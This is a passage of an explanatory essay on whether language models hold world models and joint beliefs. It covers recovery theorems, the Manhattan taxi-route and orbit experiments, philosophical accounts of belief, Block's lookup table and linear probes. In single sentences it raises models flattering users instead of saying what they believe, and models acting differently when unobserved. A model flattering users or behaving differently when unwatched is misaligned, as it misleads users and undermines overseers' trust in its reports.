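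Suppose a robot has to push a sticky door, which opens 70% of the time. The observer gives it a goal that it can meet in two ways. If the robot turns left first, it succeeds if the door opens at most $r$ times in ten pushes, and if it turns right first, it succeeds if the door opens more than $r$ times. The robot can't influence the door, so it should choose the likelier outcome, and its first turn reveals which one that is.

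When $r$ is 6, the chance of at most six openings is about 35%, so a perfect robot turns right. When $r$ is 7, the chance of at most seven openings is about 62%, so it turns left. The observer can infer from a switch at 7 that the door opens with a probability between roughly 0.65 and 0.74. With 100 pushes, the switch comes at 70, and the range narrows to about 0.694 to 0.704. The number of pushes gives the observer a scale to compare the unknown probability with, as the red balls did in Ana's case.

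An imperfect robot may switch a little early or late, when the two outcomes are almost equally likely. The theorem bounds the resulting error. If $q$ is the true probability of a transition and $\hat q$ is the observer's estimate of it, then

$$|\hat q - q| \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{2q(1-q)}{(1-\delta)(n-1)}}.$$

For a transition probability of 0.7 and a $\delta$ of 0.1, the error is at most about 0.07 at depth 100 and 0.007 at depth 10,000. Even an agent that fails most of the time reveals an accurate model if its goals are deep enough. Rare events are harder to recover. For a transition with a probability of 0.001, the error bound at depth 100 is almost five times the probability, so the agent may have no information about it.

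At depth 1 the bound is infinite, and Richens and colleagues prove that no other method could do better. If an agent is perfect at goals it must reach with its next move, but no good at longer ones, its choices put no limits on any transition probability. Suppose it pushes the door when it could have kicked it. The observer can infer that pushing is likelier to open the door, but the agent would make the same choice whether the chances were 90% for pushing and 80% for kicking, or 2% and 1%.

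Richens and colleagues tried a simplified version of the procedure on an agent in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agent broke the theorem's assumptions because it failed some goals completely at every depth. The average error of the recovered model still shrank roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ was the greatest depth at which the agent's average performance stayed near the best possible.

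Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, drops two of the assumptions, so the agent may choose at random and doesn't need to see the full state of its environment. For agents that choose at random, $\delta$ has to be below 1/2. A robot that tosses a coin to choose between left and right picks the likelier outcome half the time, so it always achieves at least half the best possible success rate without knowing anything about the door. Below that limit, the model can still be recovered, but randomness makes it less accurate. For the 70% door with $\delta$ at 0.1 and goals of depth 201, the guaranteed error rises from about 0.048 to 0.074. Cifuentes also shows that the agent needs to be competent at far fewer goals than the original statement required.

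### In what sense the agent contains a model

The title of Richens and colleagues' paper can be read as claiming more than the theorem proves. They acknowledge that the theorem shows only that the agent's policy encodes a world model, and doesn't establish whether the agent uses that model to plan or what the agent knows.

A lookup table satisfies the theorem. An environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 possible transitions. If the observer sets 50 either-or goals for each transition, a table of 100,000 first moves covers them all. The agent also needs directions back to each state so that it can try again, but these depend only on which routes are possible. No entry in the table contains the number 0.7, which an observer has to infer by comparing the entries for $r = 6$ and $r = 7$.

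The table carries information about the door, which must have come from training or a programmer. This improves on Savage's theorem, which can assign beliefs to an agent that has learned nothing about its surroundings. Claim (a) becomes stronger, because the joint model that fits the choices must also be approximately true. Claim (b) holds only in the weak sense that the agent's workings, taken over all the goals it might be given, determine the model. Richens and colleagues add that a capable agent's activations must encode a world model, since they produce its policy. But on any one task the activations only have to produce the right move, and the observer needs moves from many tasks to recover a single probability.

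The procedure also recovers each transition probability separately, from its own set of goals. The recovered probabilities are consistent with one another because each is close to the true value, and the true values are consistent. The procedure would therefore recover the same coherent model from an agent with 2,000 separate habits, each well tuned by experience, as from an agent that consulted a model of the world. Accuracy can produce coherence even if the agent does not represent its beliefs jointly.

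One variant of the theorem concerns the agent's own beliefs, which may be false. It assumes that the agent performs nearly optimally as judged by its own world model, rather than competently in the real environment. The same procedure then recovers that model. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that this amounts to assuming the agent has a world model.

### The taxi map

No language model meets the theorem's conditions for the world at large. A more practical approach is to pick a small world whose rules researchers know and check whether a trained network's outputs follow those rules.

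The usual test, whether the network's next move is legal, can be very misleading. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a game in which players drop discs into seven columns until every column is full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, even though it keeps no record of the board.

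They proposed two better tests, based on Myhill–Nerode equivalence, which groups histories that have the same legal continuations. The compression test takes two histories that lead to the same state and checks whether the network allows the same continuations after both. The distinction test takes two histories that lead to different states and checks whether the network identifies the continuations that are legal after one but not the other.

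For their main experiment, they turned taxi rides in Manhattan into sequences of directions on a map of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each sequence gave a start, a destination and a list of turns such as "north" or "east". They trained one network on shortest routes, one on routes that were shortest after random changes to street lengths, and one on random walks through the city. All three almost always made legal turns, and the network trained on shortest routes found the shortest route for 97% of new trips.

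| Training routes | Compression score | Distinction score (share of distinguishing continuations found) | Valid routes, no detours | Valid routes, 10% random detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 0.20 | 99% | 8% |
| Shortest, altered lengths | 0.05 | 0.24 | 96% | 3% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 100% |

For the detour columns, the researchers replaced some of the network's turns with other legal turns and checked whether it still reached the destination along real streets.

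The compression score is strict because the same continuations are legal after any two histories that lead to the same state, and a network fails a pair completely if it allows even one continuation after one history but not the other. A network "allows" a turn if it gives it a probability above 1%, so it fails if it gives a turn 1.1% after one route and 0.9% after another. (Vafa and colleagues also tried other thresholds and rules.) The distinction scores of the first two networks are also doubtful, because a network trained on efficient routes may learn to give a legal but wasteful turn a low probability. But a preference for short routes doesn't explain the detour results. A driver who knew the map would find another way after a wrong turn, whereas these networks mostly produced routes along streets that don't exist.

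The random-walk network is harder to judge. It completed 97% of trips even when detours were forced on half its turns, but it treated equivalent routes differently in half of the compression tests. Vafa and colleagues drew a map from 6,400 trips the network generated, keeping the real intersections and adding false streets only when a trip required them. On this map, streets ran in impossible directions and passed over one another. The researchers then added random errors to correct routes at the network's own error rate and drew a second map from those routes, which was much closer to the real one. The network's mistakes were therefore more than occasional errors by a system with the right map.

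The map came entirely from the network's outputs, although Communications of the ACM's *Language Models Wrestle with Gaps in Understanding* describes it as derived from the network's internal state. The map is evidence about claim (a), that no sensible street map fits what the network does. In the same article, Levinstein suggests that language models hold partial models of some parts of the world alongside shallower rules of thumb. That description would fit the random-walk network well.

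Vafa and colleagues also tested chatbots, all now old, on puzzles about three people in three seats. The state in these puzzles is the set of seatings still possible. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a single solution, but its compression score was only 0.21, so when two sets of clues left the same seatings possible, it usually judged further statements differently after one set than after the other. The best score was 0.53, for Qwen 1.5 110B, although the paper's text puts every model below 40%.

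### What a network learns next

A network could also have a good model of the world that its ordinary task never uses. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) therefore tested how a trained network generalises from a few examples of a new task. Someone who knows Newton's laws can infer a lot about a planet from very little data, and they reasoned that a network with the same knowledge should generalise in line with those laws. The method goes beyond a behavioural test because it retrains the network, but the evidence still comes only from the network's outputs.

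They trained a network on ten million simulated solar systems until its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variance in the planets' positions. Then they retrained it to predict the gravitational force on each planet. A planet's mass barely affects its path around a much heavier sun, so the mass can't be inferred from positions alone. The researchers included two known forces from each test system in the training data, leaving the network to learn how force changes with distance.

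The network did not learn Newton's law, in which force is proportional to $m_1 m_2 / r^2$. A search for the formula that best described its predictions gave a different result for each of five samples of solar systems. One was $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which doesn't involve distance. The same search recovered the correct law from a simple comparison model that was given the true masses, positions and velocities. The network seems to have learned to predict how orbits continue without learning a general account of what causes them, much as Kepler described the planets' paths before Newton explained them.

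In simpler worlds, the researchers retrained networks on 100 small sets of made-up labels, in which histories leading to the same state always shared a label. They gave each network two scores, the first for giving the same label to histories with the same state and the second for giving different labels to histories with different states. A score of 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. On a line with five positions, a transformer (the design behind most language models) scored 0.48 and 0.68, although its top prediction was always a legal move. An older design, the LSTM, scored 0.78 and 0.92. On the board game Othello, the transformer scored 0.70 and 0.62. An untrained transformer scored 0.71 and 0.84, so learning to play had not made the transformer more inclined to generalise by board position.

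The networks tended to err by treating two different positions alike when both allowed the same next moves. Training a network to predict moves favours tracking which moves are legal, which takes less information than tracking the whole board. So a low score for the true world model may mean that the network generalises from a coarser one. Vafa and colleagues note that their method is limited to testing world models that the researchers have thought of in advance.

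### Failed tests and failed elicitation

*Beyond Behavioural Evaluations for Assessing World Models*, a 2025 paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, objects to concluding from such scores that a network lacks a world model. Studies of the internals of networks trained on Othello suggest that they have robust world models, while behavioural tests suggest otherwise. The paper argues that anyone who says a world model is missing must either look inside the network or give reasons to think that the test brought out everything the network could do. It proposes a protocol that combines testing with elicitation, which means bringing out a system's full ability.

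This is a fair demand, most clearly for the chatbots given seating puzzles. They might have scored higher with a different prompt or time to reason in writing, just as Filbry and colleagues' models came close to exact probabilities once they could work through a problem first. Richens and colleagues concede that their own procedure has a similar limit. An agent may have learned a world model and still plan badly, in which case its choices won't reveal the model but a probe might.

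The objection is weaker for the taxi networks. They were trained only to give directions, in a single format, so it is hard to say how anyone could have elicited their knowledge better. A linear probe could read the current intersection from their activations in more than 90% of cases, so the networks did contain information about their location. But if a network contains that information and still gives directions down streets that don't exist, claim (c) is doubtful for those directions, whatever we decide about (b).

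Retraining a network to output its model directly is one way to meet the demand. In the 2025 paper, Vafa and colleagues took networks that had learned Othello moves and retrained them to output the whole board. The boards often contained errors but allowed the same next moves as the real ones. This isn't conclusive, because too little retraining may fail to bring out what the network had already learned, and enough of it can teach the network something new.

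## Whether belief depends on what is inside

Both sides of the dispute over failed tests assume that a world model is something inside a network, which a test may or may not reveal. Many philosophers would reject the same assumption about belief. They think a system is a believer if it would answer and act as a believer does in every situation it might face. Its internals matter only because they produce that behavior. If these philosophers are right, a strong version of claim (a) is enough for belief, and claims (b) and (c) concern how the system happens to work. Their opponents think a belief must be a particular kind of internal state with particular effects.

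### Belief as the best interpretation

In the 1970s Donald Davidson asked how someone could come to understand a speaker without a dictionary or any prior knowledge of the speaker's opinions. The interpreter can observe which sentences the speaker accepts and when, but acceptance depends on both what the speaker believes and what the speaker's words mean, and the interpreter knows neither. In one of Davidson's examples, a kind of sailing boat called a ketch goes by and your companion admires the "yawl", a similar boat with its second mast further back. From that one remark, you can't tell whether your companion has misjudged where the mast is or uses the word "yawl" for what you call a ketch.

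Davidson's solution was to work out meanings and beliefs together, much as Savage's theorem assigns probabilities and values together. The interpreter looks for an account of everything the speaker says that makes the speaker mostly consistent and mostly right about obvious things. Davidson called this the principle of charity. Beliefs therefore come in large groups. Davidson thought nobody could wonder whether a gun is loaded without having many other beliefs about guns and physical objects, although no particular set of these beliefs is required.

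An interpreter who follows this method is always fitting a joint model. The result's coherence is partly built in, because charity requires the interpreter to prefer coherent readings, but some sets of answers are too contradictory for any sensible reading. Davidson also held that a fully informed interpreter could learn everything about what a speaker believes, though he thought present behaviour was not quite enough. In 1987 he imagined lightning turning a dead tree into an exact copy of him, and denied that the copy had thoughts, because it had never learned its words.

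Daniel Dennett held that a system has beliefs if we can reliably predict its behaviour across a wide range of situations by taking what he called the intentional stance. For a chess computer, this means predicting its moves by asking what a sensible player would do in its position, which is usually quicker than working them out from its circuits or its program.

Dennett (1991) argued in *Real Patterns* that belief on this view need not be a convenient fiction, because a pattern is real if it allows a description of the data that is shorter than a full list. Suppose a player in the guessing game picks a number from 1 to 1,000 and answers 10,000 yes-or-no questions about it. A full list of the answers takes 10,000 bits. "The number is 7" takes about 10 bits, plus some general rules for answering questions about numbers. If the player gets 1% of the answers wrong, we can list the 100 exceptions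 in about 1,400 bits, and the description is still far shorter than the full list. If half the answers were wrong, listing the exceptions would take more bits than listing all the answers, so there would be no real pattern in Dennett's sense.

By this standard, a joint model describes something real if it fits many answers and is much shorter than the list of them, even if no part of the system encodes the model. Dennett expected something inside the system to explain why such predictions succeed. But he thought we look for internal representations because we have already identified the system as a believer.

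Dennett also accepted that two interpretations might do about equally well. One interpreter might credit a person with simple beliefs and many lapses, and another with more complicated beliefs and fewer lapses. The two could predict different behaviour in future. He held that there might be no deeper fact about which set of beliefs the person really had. He would presumably have said the same about the number machine and the two-counter machine, which always give the same answers. On his view, their different mechanisms give us no reason to assign them different beliefs.

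### Belief as a pattern of dispositions

In *Superficialism about Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”*, Schwitzgebel uses "superficialism" for views on which belief depends only on readily observed facts. On Schwitzgebel's own version, to believe that plaid dungarees are hideous is to be disposed to say so, avoid wearing them, feel revolted at the sight of them, and think less of a friend's taste for buying them. On this view, believing is like being an extravert. An extravert's brain explains the outgoing behaviour, but a person with the same dispositions and a very different brain would be just as extraverted.

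Schwitzgebel's argument that belief depends on dispositions rather than internal design is partly practical. We care what people believe because we care what they will do, feel and infer. If we met creatures with the same dispositions as us but a different internal design, and decided that they only "schmelieved" things, we would soon want a word for what believing and schmelieving have in common. Schwitzgebel thinks that word would be more useful than "belief", and that it may name what we meant by "belief" all along.

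One objection to treating belief as a pattern of behaviour is that beliefs cause actions. If Ana took an umbrella because she believed it would rain, the objection goes, her belief can't be just a pattern that includes taking the umbrella, since a pattern can't cause part of itself. Schwitzgebel replies that "because" need not refer to a hidden cause, since we also say that a glass broke because it was fragile. This reply works as an account of how people talk, but we can still ask what makes the glass fragile. Claims (b) and (c) address the equivalent questions about a system's answers.

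Schwitzgebel's full account of belief includes conscious experience, which nobody knows how to test for in machines. For AI systems, Schwitzgebel therefore defines a substitute, belief\*, by behaviour alone. A language model has the belief\* that Paris is the capital of France if it consistently says so when asked, relies on it when it is relevant, rarely denies it, and usually draws the obvious conclusions from it together with its other beliefs\*. These dispositions must also be fairly stable unless new evidence comes in. The condition about drawing conclusions means that beliefs\* come in groups, as beliefs do on Davidson's account.

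Schwitzgebel thinks models from early 2025 probably met this standard for common knowledge, such as the fact about Paris, but not in general. For example, when asked which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table, Claude 3.7 Sonnet first answered iron, then listed the elements in order and concluded in the same reply that it was cobalt. ChatGPT 4.5 sometimes ranked waffles above eggs and sometimes below them.

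Dispositions include what a system would have said if someone had asked something else, so a dispositionalist has to look at the whole response profile. If a chatbot names 7 at the end of a guessing game but would have named 3 in another branch from the same earlier point, then at the earlier point it did not have the belief\* that its number was 7. Branching therefore tests belief\* directly, without examining the system's internals.

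### Aunt Bertha's table

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block described a machine meant to show that no amount of sensible behaviour is enough for intelligence. The machine holds typed conversations of up to an hour. Its programmers write one sensible reply to every possible opening remark, then one to every remark that could follow, and so on until the replies cover a full hour of conversation. To keep the replies convincing, they might base them all on what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. The machine only finds its place in this enormous tree of remarks and replies and prints the reply stored there.

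Block concluded that the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster" and that any wit in its replies belongs to the programmers. He compared it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. He was arguing against the claim that being able to converse sensibly is enough for intelligence. By intelligence he meant having thought or reason, and if the machine has no thoughts, it has no beliefs either.

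The table would also pass the coherence tests in this reference. If we asked in one branch where Aunt Bertha was born and in another where she went to school, the replies would fit together, because the programmers had one person in mind. The joint model that produced the answers was in the programmers' heads before the conversation began. Inside the machine, every reply is a separate entry, so if we changed the one that names her birthplace, all the others would stay the same.

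Language models raise a milder version of the same worry. They learn from text by people who mostly had coherent views about, say, the geography of France, so a model could have picked up some of that coherence along with the individual answers.

McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, objects to denying that the table has mental states. If a computer model of a mind is possible, another program could convert it into a table automatically, without programmers acting out the conversations. The table would be an optimised version of the original program, and McDermott argues that we should grant it whatever mental states we would grant the original.

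One can doubt this, since all the reasoning took place during the conversion. The conversion also preserves the behaviour but destroys the way the answers depend on one another, which is what we are looking for in joint belief. The original program might have derived a hundred replies from a single record of Bertha's birthplace, so that changing the record would have changed them all. In the table, someone would have to change a hundred entries.

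### How big the table would be

The most common reply to Block is that nobody could build his machine. Block considered this objection himself. He supposed that a speaker can choose from about $10^{15}$ meaningful 20-word sentences and that an hour's conversation contains 100 sentences, which makes $10^{1500}$ possible conversations.

The tree is smaller because it needs only one reply for each series of remarks by the questioner. If the questioner has $10^{15}$ options at each turn, a conversation with $k$ remarks needs

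$$10^{15} + 10^{30} + \dots + 10^{15k} \approx 10^{15k}$$

stored replies.

| Remarks by the questioner | Stored replies needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | $10^{15}$ |
| 2 | $10^{30}$ |
| 5 | $10^{75}$ |
| 6 | $10^{90}$ |
| 50 (about an hour) | $10^{750}$ |

The observable universe contains roughly $10^{80}$ atoms, so a table that stored one reply per atom would run out of room at the sixth remark. Even if the questioner always chose from the same 1,000 remarks, the table would still run out at the 27th.

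Block answered that his machine only has to be logically possible, because he was attacking a claim about what intelligence is. An opponent who redefines intelligence as sensible conversation produced without an exponentially growing table has added a condition on what happens inside, which is what Block wanted. His answer seems right, so the size of the table doesn't show that belief consists in behaviour. It may still show what behaviour is evidence of, which is more useful to someone questioning an actual chatbot.

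Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, grants that Block's lookup table is possible in principle, but estimates that even a table as big as the universe could cover less than a minute of conversation. A machine that talks sensibly for longer, whatever the questioner chooses to say, must be doing something other than looking up replies. The evidence is statistical, since a machine typing at random could pass by luck, but more questioning can make that as unlikely as we like. Shieber claims only that this defeats Block's argument, and leaves open whether another argument against the Turing test might succeed.

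The limit is much tighter for a real network. One with a trillion 16-bit weights holds $1.6 \times 10^{13}$ bits, about a sixtieth of what it would need to store a yes or no for each of $10^{15}$ possible opening questions. If it answers most of them sensibly, it has to work out many of the answers from something more compact than a list.

### Why a compact system may still lack a shared state

The argument from size doesn't support the stronger claim that the compact thing must be a single model of the world.

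Limited memory forces a system's answers to depend on one another. A machine with $B$ bits of memory, run in a fixed way, can produce at most $2^B$ different patterns of answers, while $Q$ yes-or-no questions have $2^Q$ possible patterns. If $Q$ is much larger than $B$, the machine can't produce most of them. But the dependence need not be logical. A tiny program that answers yes whenever a question contains an even number of letters will answer yes to both "Is it 7?" and "Is it 3?".

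A system can't give good answers by following a rule as silly as that one, but it doesn't need one shared state to give them. For example, a system might give the distance and direction between any two of 1,000 towns. A full list covering all 499,500 pairs would contain 999,000 answers, while a single map needs only 2,000 numbers, two coordinates for each town. But the system could also use one map for distances and another for directions, each with its own mistakes. The two maps would need 4,000 numbers, still about 250 times shorter than the list. No single state would then determine both kinds of answer, and the distances could contradict the directions.

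The size argument is overwhelming against Block's table, because a table covering an hour's conversation would be too big by a factor with hundreds of zeros. The argument is much weaker against the second map, which would only double the memory needed. Even a hundred overlapping maps would take only a hundred times as much memory as one. A shortage of memory might push a network to merge them, but we would need to know how much memory it had and whether its training could find the merged version.

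Mistakes are better evidence of a shared state than memory limits are. If the system has separate maps for distances and directions, and each misplaces 50 of the 1,000 towns at random, only two or three towns should be misplaced on both. If it has one map, every misplaced town should distort both the distances and the directions, and in matching ways. A questioner could check this by asking about distances and directions in separate branches, so that the system could not copy its earlier mistakes. Correct answers are much less informative, because two accurate maps agree even if they are unconnected.

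Matching mistakes would not be conclusive, because both maps might have come from the same faulty atlas. Similarly, much of a language model's training text repeats the same errors. A system with two identical copies of a map would also answer exactly like a system with one, until someone altered one of the copies.

Block also did not think that compactness was enough for a mind. He imagined a robot whose computer contains a theory of your psychology and a description of your current mental state, and uses them to work out what you would do. The robot needs no giant table. It stores a description of your beliefs and bases its behaviour on that description, so claims (b) and (c) are both true of it. Block suggested that the robot might only be simulating your thinking without doing any of its own, though Shieber reports that Block later felt this part of the paper went too far. Looking for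 a joint-belief representation may therefore be different from looking for a mind.

### Beliefs as separate causes

Block showed that one kind of mechanism is wrong for belief but did not say which kind is right. Jerry Fodor had already proposed, in *The Language of Thought* (1975), that to believe something is to have an internal sentence that means it, stored where it can combine with other such sentences to produce inferences and actions. This would explain why anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John, because both sentences have the same parts.

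Dennett's counterexample was a chess program that, according to a rival program's designer, "thought" it should get its queen out early. The description was useful and accurate, but no such rule was written anywhere in the program. The habit came from many other details working together. Fodor replied that his theory requires a system to represent what it thinks about, such as the position of the queen, but not the rules it follows in thinking, and that bringing the queen out early is one of those rules. This reply answers the counterexample but makes the theory harder to apply to a language model, because we would have to know which of the model's regularities are beliefs and which are habits before we could say what to look for inside it.

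In 1990 William Ramsey, Stephen Stich and Joseph Garon drew a stricter requirement from everyday talk about belief. Suppose Alice goes to her office. She wants to check her email and to speak to her research assistant, and she believes she can do either there. We think it makes sense to ask which of these reasons led her to go, even if either could have. We also think that someone can gain or lose one belief while most of their others stay the same. Ramsey, Stich and Garon called states that work like this functionally discrete.

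They then trained a small network, with four units in its middle layer, to judge whether 16 simple statements such as "dogs have fur" were true. They could not match any unit or connection to a particular statement, because information about all 16 was spread over the same connections. When they trained a second network on the same statements plus one more, its connections differed from the first network's throughout. They argued that it made no sense to ask which stored statement had caused a given answer. They concluded that if human memory works like that, there are no beliefs as we ordinarily understand them.

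One reply to Ramsey, Stich and Garon is that they should have looked at a network's activations, which may form clear patterns even if its weights do not. They answered that activations are temporary, while a person still believes that dogs have fur when thinking about something else. Dennett more radically denied that people make any claim about internal parts when they ordinarily talk about belief, so a network without discrete parts would not show that such talk is mistaken. Later proposals for language models, such as Herrmann and Levinstein's four criteria for belief-like representations, do not list discreteness as a requirement.

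Functional discreteness is an odd requirement for joint belief. A list of separately stored statements meets it perfectly, but nothing in the list makes the statements fit together. In the small network, all the answers depend on the same connections, but that doesn't make its beliefs joint either, because altering a connection may change many answers at once without keeping them consistent. By contrast, if we move a town on a map, all the distances to it change together and remain consistent with one another.

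### Maps instead of sentences

Frank Ramsey (not the Ramsey of the 1990 paper) wrote in 1929 that a belief is a map by which we steer. David Lewis, David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson later used the comparison to argue against the view that beliefs are internal sentences. No part of a map shows only that Lyon is south of Dijon, because the positions of the two cities also determine how far apart they are and where each lies relative to every other place on the map. Lewis therefore thought the plural "beliefs" was misleading. He compared it to "the blues", which is plural in form but doesn't refer to several separate things.

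A map holds many beliefs at once, so if beliefs are map-like, they are held jointly. A map also rules out some contradictions that a list of sentences can contain. For example, no flat map can put A 10 km from B, B 10 km from C, and A 50 km from C.

Someone can favour maps and still think that behaviour is not enough. McDermott notes that Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson use Block's table to argue that a mind needs more than the right inputs and outputs. In their view the map has to be inside, guiding what the person does.

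Some beliefs are easy to express in sentences but hard to draw on a map, such as the belief that the pub is either north or south of the river, or that no pub in the county serves food. Robert Stalnaker's version avoids this difficulty by describing a person's belief state as the set of all the ways the world could be, as far as the person is concerned. The person believes something if it is true in all of them. For example, they believe the pub is either north or south of the river if it is north in some of these possible worlds and south in all the others. If we also give each possible world a probability, we have a joint distribution.

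A system holds its beliefs jointly when it uses the same stored information for many answers, whether that information takes the form of sentences or a map. We could write a map as 1,000 sentences, each giving the coordinates of one town, and a system that worked out every distance from those sentences would hold its beliefs about distances jointly. In the guessing game, the single sentence "The number is 7" fixes the answer to every question.

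### One believer with several maps

Stalnaker's account has a well-known difficulty. If a person's beliefs are whatever is true in all of a set of possible worlds, the person must believe every logical consequence of those beliefs, including theorems nobody has proved. The account also rules out contradictory beliefs, which real people have. Lewis, for example, wrote in 1982 that he had once believed that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east–west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel.

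Both philosophers suggested that a person's beliefs are fragmented between more than one belief state. One picture of the town guided Lewis on some occasions and another guided him on others, and he noticed the conflict only when he put them together.

Adam Elga and Agustín Rayo have turned the idea into a detailed theory. Their example is someone who can't think of an English word that ends in "mt" but immediately agrees that "dreamt" is one. This person can use the fact for one task but not the other, so we can't describe them by saying simply that they know it or don't know it. Elga and Rayo therefore represent a mind by a family of probability assignments, each tied to the conditions in which the person draws on it. Each assignment has to be coherent to some degree, but they don't all have to agree.

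Language models have shown something similar. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein 2026) mentions the "reversal curse", in which a model that can complete "A is B" fails when the question requires "B is A". This failure is hard to reconcile with a single map, since a map that shows the distance from Lyon to Dijon also shows the distance from Dijon to Lyon. We would expect it if the wording of the question determines which information the model can use.

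If fragmentation is possible, a believer need not have one joint state, and contradictions between answers don't show that a system has no beliefs. But if we allow a separate fragment for every question, any set of answers fits, and we have only redescribed question-by-question answering. A fragmentation theory adds something only if it uses far fewer fragments than there are questions and specifies in advance which questions belong to which fragment. Dennett's test is useful here because a theory with a few fragments gives a short description of the answers, and a theory with thousands may not.

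We could test this by asking about the same set of events in several styles, such as a news quiz, a bet and a medical form. If each style draws on its own fragment, the answers within a style should fit a joint distribution, even though answers in different styles conflict. If the model works out each answer separately, answers within each style should conflict too. Andrews and Sarkar's results give some support to the second possibility for some models, whose answers conflicted even though all the questions were about one stock and in the same style. The most coherent model they tested gave answers that came very close to fitting a joint distribution, so models may differ in this respect.

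### The dispute about language models

Goldstein and Levinstein review the main philosophical theories of what makes an internal state represent something, and argue that language models meet the conditions of each. They are more cautious about whether the models have beliefs and desires. Most theories also require a believer to act on its beliefs in pursuit of goals, and Goldstein and Levinstein consider the evidence that language models do this inconclusive. Coding agents that plan and carry out long tasks are evidence in favour, but users set the agents' goals, and each new session typically starts without memory of the last.

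They think instability may be the most serious problem, since a small change of wording can change a model's behaviour, and they suggest two replies. One is that each conversation creates a new agent with its own beliefs, which would explain why answers often agree within a chat but not between chats. However, it doesn't explain the Hangman games in which Baldelli and colleagues discarded the model's hidden reasoning. All the branches of a game started from the same conversation, so they should have had the same agent, but its answers about its secret word conflicted.

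The other reply is that the model has stable beliefs and a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and doesn't always say what it believes. That could well explain flattery, but it is a less natural explanation of Kang's results. There, just swapping the letters attached to two options changed the size and direction of the order effect, and it is hard to see why a user would prefer one arrangement of letters.

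In *Going Whole Hog* (2025), Cappelen and Dever argue more directly for a much stronger conclusion, that ChatGPT is a complete cognitive agent with beliefs, desires and plans. They start from everyday observations, such as that ChatGPT understands a question and answers it, and add assumptions about how mental states are connected. They deny both that this argument relies on defining mental states by their function and that research on a model's mechanisms can help us discover its mental states.

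Much of their case objects to bad arguments against AI minds. They point out that calling a model "just autocomplete" doesn't prove that it has no mind. Michael Jordan is a basketball player, but that doesn't show that he is just a basketball player. They also warn against treating poor performance as proof that a capacity is missing, since children give irrelevant answers and invent things, and we don't doubt that children have minds.

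Those are good points about whether a system has a mind, but they help less with whether its beliefs are joint. If we assume that anything that answers a question has connected beliefs, we can't use its answers to find out whether they are connected. Contradictory answers are also evidence about where the answers come from, not just poor performance. Someone who is asked to choose a secret number and says yes to two different guesses may have a rich mental life, but they haven't answered both questions honestly from one chosen number.

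*Beyond Behavior* (Konigsberg, 2026) criticises AI researchers for inheriting Alan Turing's decision to count only behaviour as evidence. They measure correct outputs and then claim that a system reasons or understands. When a person says that something hurts, we also know that the person has a nervous system, a childhood and an evolutionary history like ours, but with a machine we have little besides its behaviour. Konigsberg wants AI researchers to study internal processes, as psychologists began to do again in the late 1950s after decades of avoiding them.

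Konigsberg overstates the case in saying that no behavioural test can distinguish a system that reasons from one that looks up its answers. A fairly short test can do this if we know roughly how much memory the system has, because the table of answers would soon be too large to fit. Konigsberg's criticism is right about systems like the two maps with identical mistakes, which no series of questions can distinguish from one map.

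Some of the disagreement is over what "belief" means. Shevlin (2026), in *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, distinguishes "deep" mental concepts, which depend on how a system works inside, from "shallow" ones, which largely don't, and counts belief as shallow. Someone who agrees can say that a model believes Paris is the capital of France and let engineers find out whether that belief shares a source with the model's other beliefs about France. Someone who thinks belief is deep will want to know about the source before saying that the model believes it.

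### What would change their minds

In *The Mimicry Trap*, Gilestro asks anyone who dismisses a machine's performance as mimicry to say in advance what evidence would change their mind, to choose something researchers could test, and to apply the same standard to people and animals. This demand is fair, and equally reasonable for those who think the performance is more than mimicry.

A dispositionalist like Schwitzgebel would say that belief\* doesn't depend on how the model produces its answers. If a model gave the same answer about manganese through rewordings, new conversations and pressure from the user, and drew the right conclusions from it, it would have the belief\*. It would still have the belief\* if thousands of separate rules turned out to produce those answers. Evidence from inside the model would matter only as a guide to behaviour that is hard to observe, such as what the model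 would do if it were certain that no one was watching.

An internal state that many answers depend on should persuade someone who thinks belief needs inner structure, if altering that state changes all of those answers consistently. Once they have ruled out a lookup table, further coherent answers alone should not sway them. If researchers found a separate state behind the answers to each type of question, that should count against joint belief, even if the answers never disagreed.

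It is harder to say what would change Cappelen and Dever's minds. They treat failures as poor performance and think research on mechanisms is the wrong kind of evidence, so only further everyday observations seem to be left.

Gilestro's requirement to treat people and machines alike poses a difficulty for those who think joint belief depends on inner structure. Nobody has shown that a person's answers about the geography of France all come from one internal state, and Lewis's beliefs about Princeton did not come from one. If joint belief requires a shared state, we can't assume that people hold their beliefs jointly.

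## Reading beliefs from a network's activations

Researchers can record every number an open network computes, which is a more complete record than they can get of a person's brain. They can also rerun the network on the same input as often as they like. The hard part is working out what the numbers mean, because each layer computes thousands of unlabeled activations per token.

### Training and checking a probe

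Suppose we want to know whether a network registers the truth of the statements it reads. We give it several thousand statements, such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya" and "Rome is the name of a country", and record the activations at one layer. We take them from the end of each statement, because earlier words can't pick up information from later ones. Then we fit a probe, which receives the activations but never sees the text. The simplest kind, a linear probe, computes

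$$p(a) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot a + c)}},$$

where $a$ is the list of activations. Fitting the probe means choosing the weights $w$ and the constant $c$ so that $p$ is close to 1 for true statements and close to 0 for false ones. If a layer had only two activations, 2 and 1, a probe with weights 1.5 and −1 and a constant of −0.5 would compute 3 − 1 − 0.5 = 1.5, which the formula turns into a probability of about 0.82. The weights pick out a direction in the space of activations, so people often call the result a truth direction.

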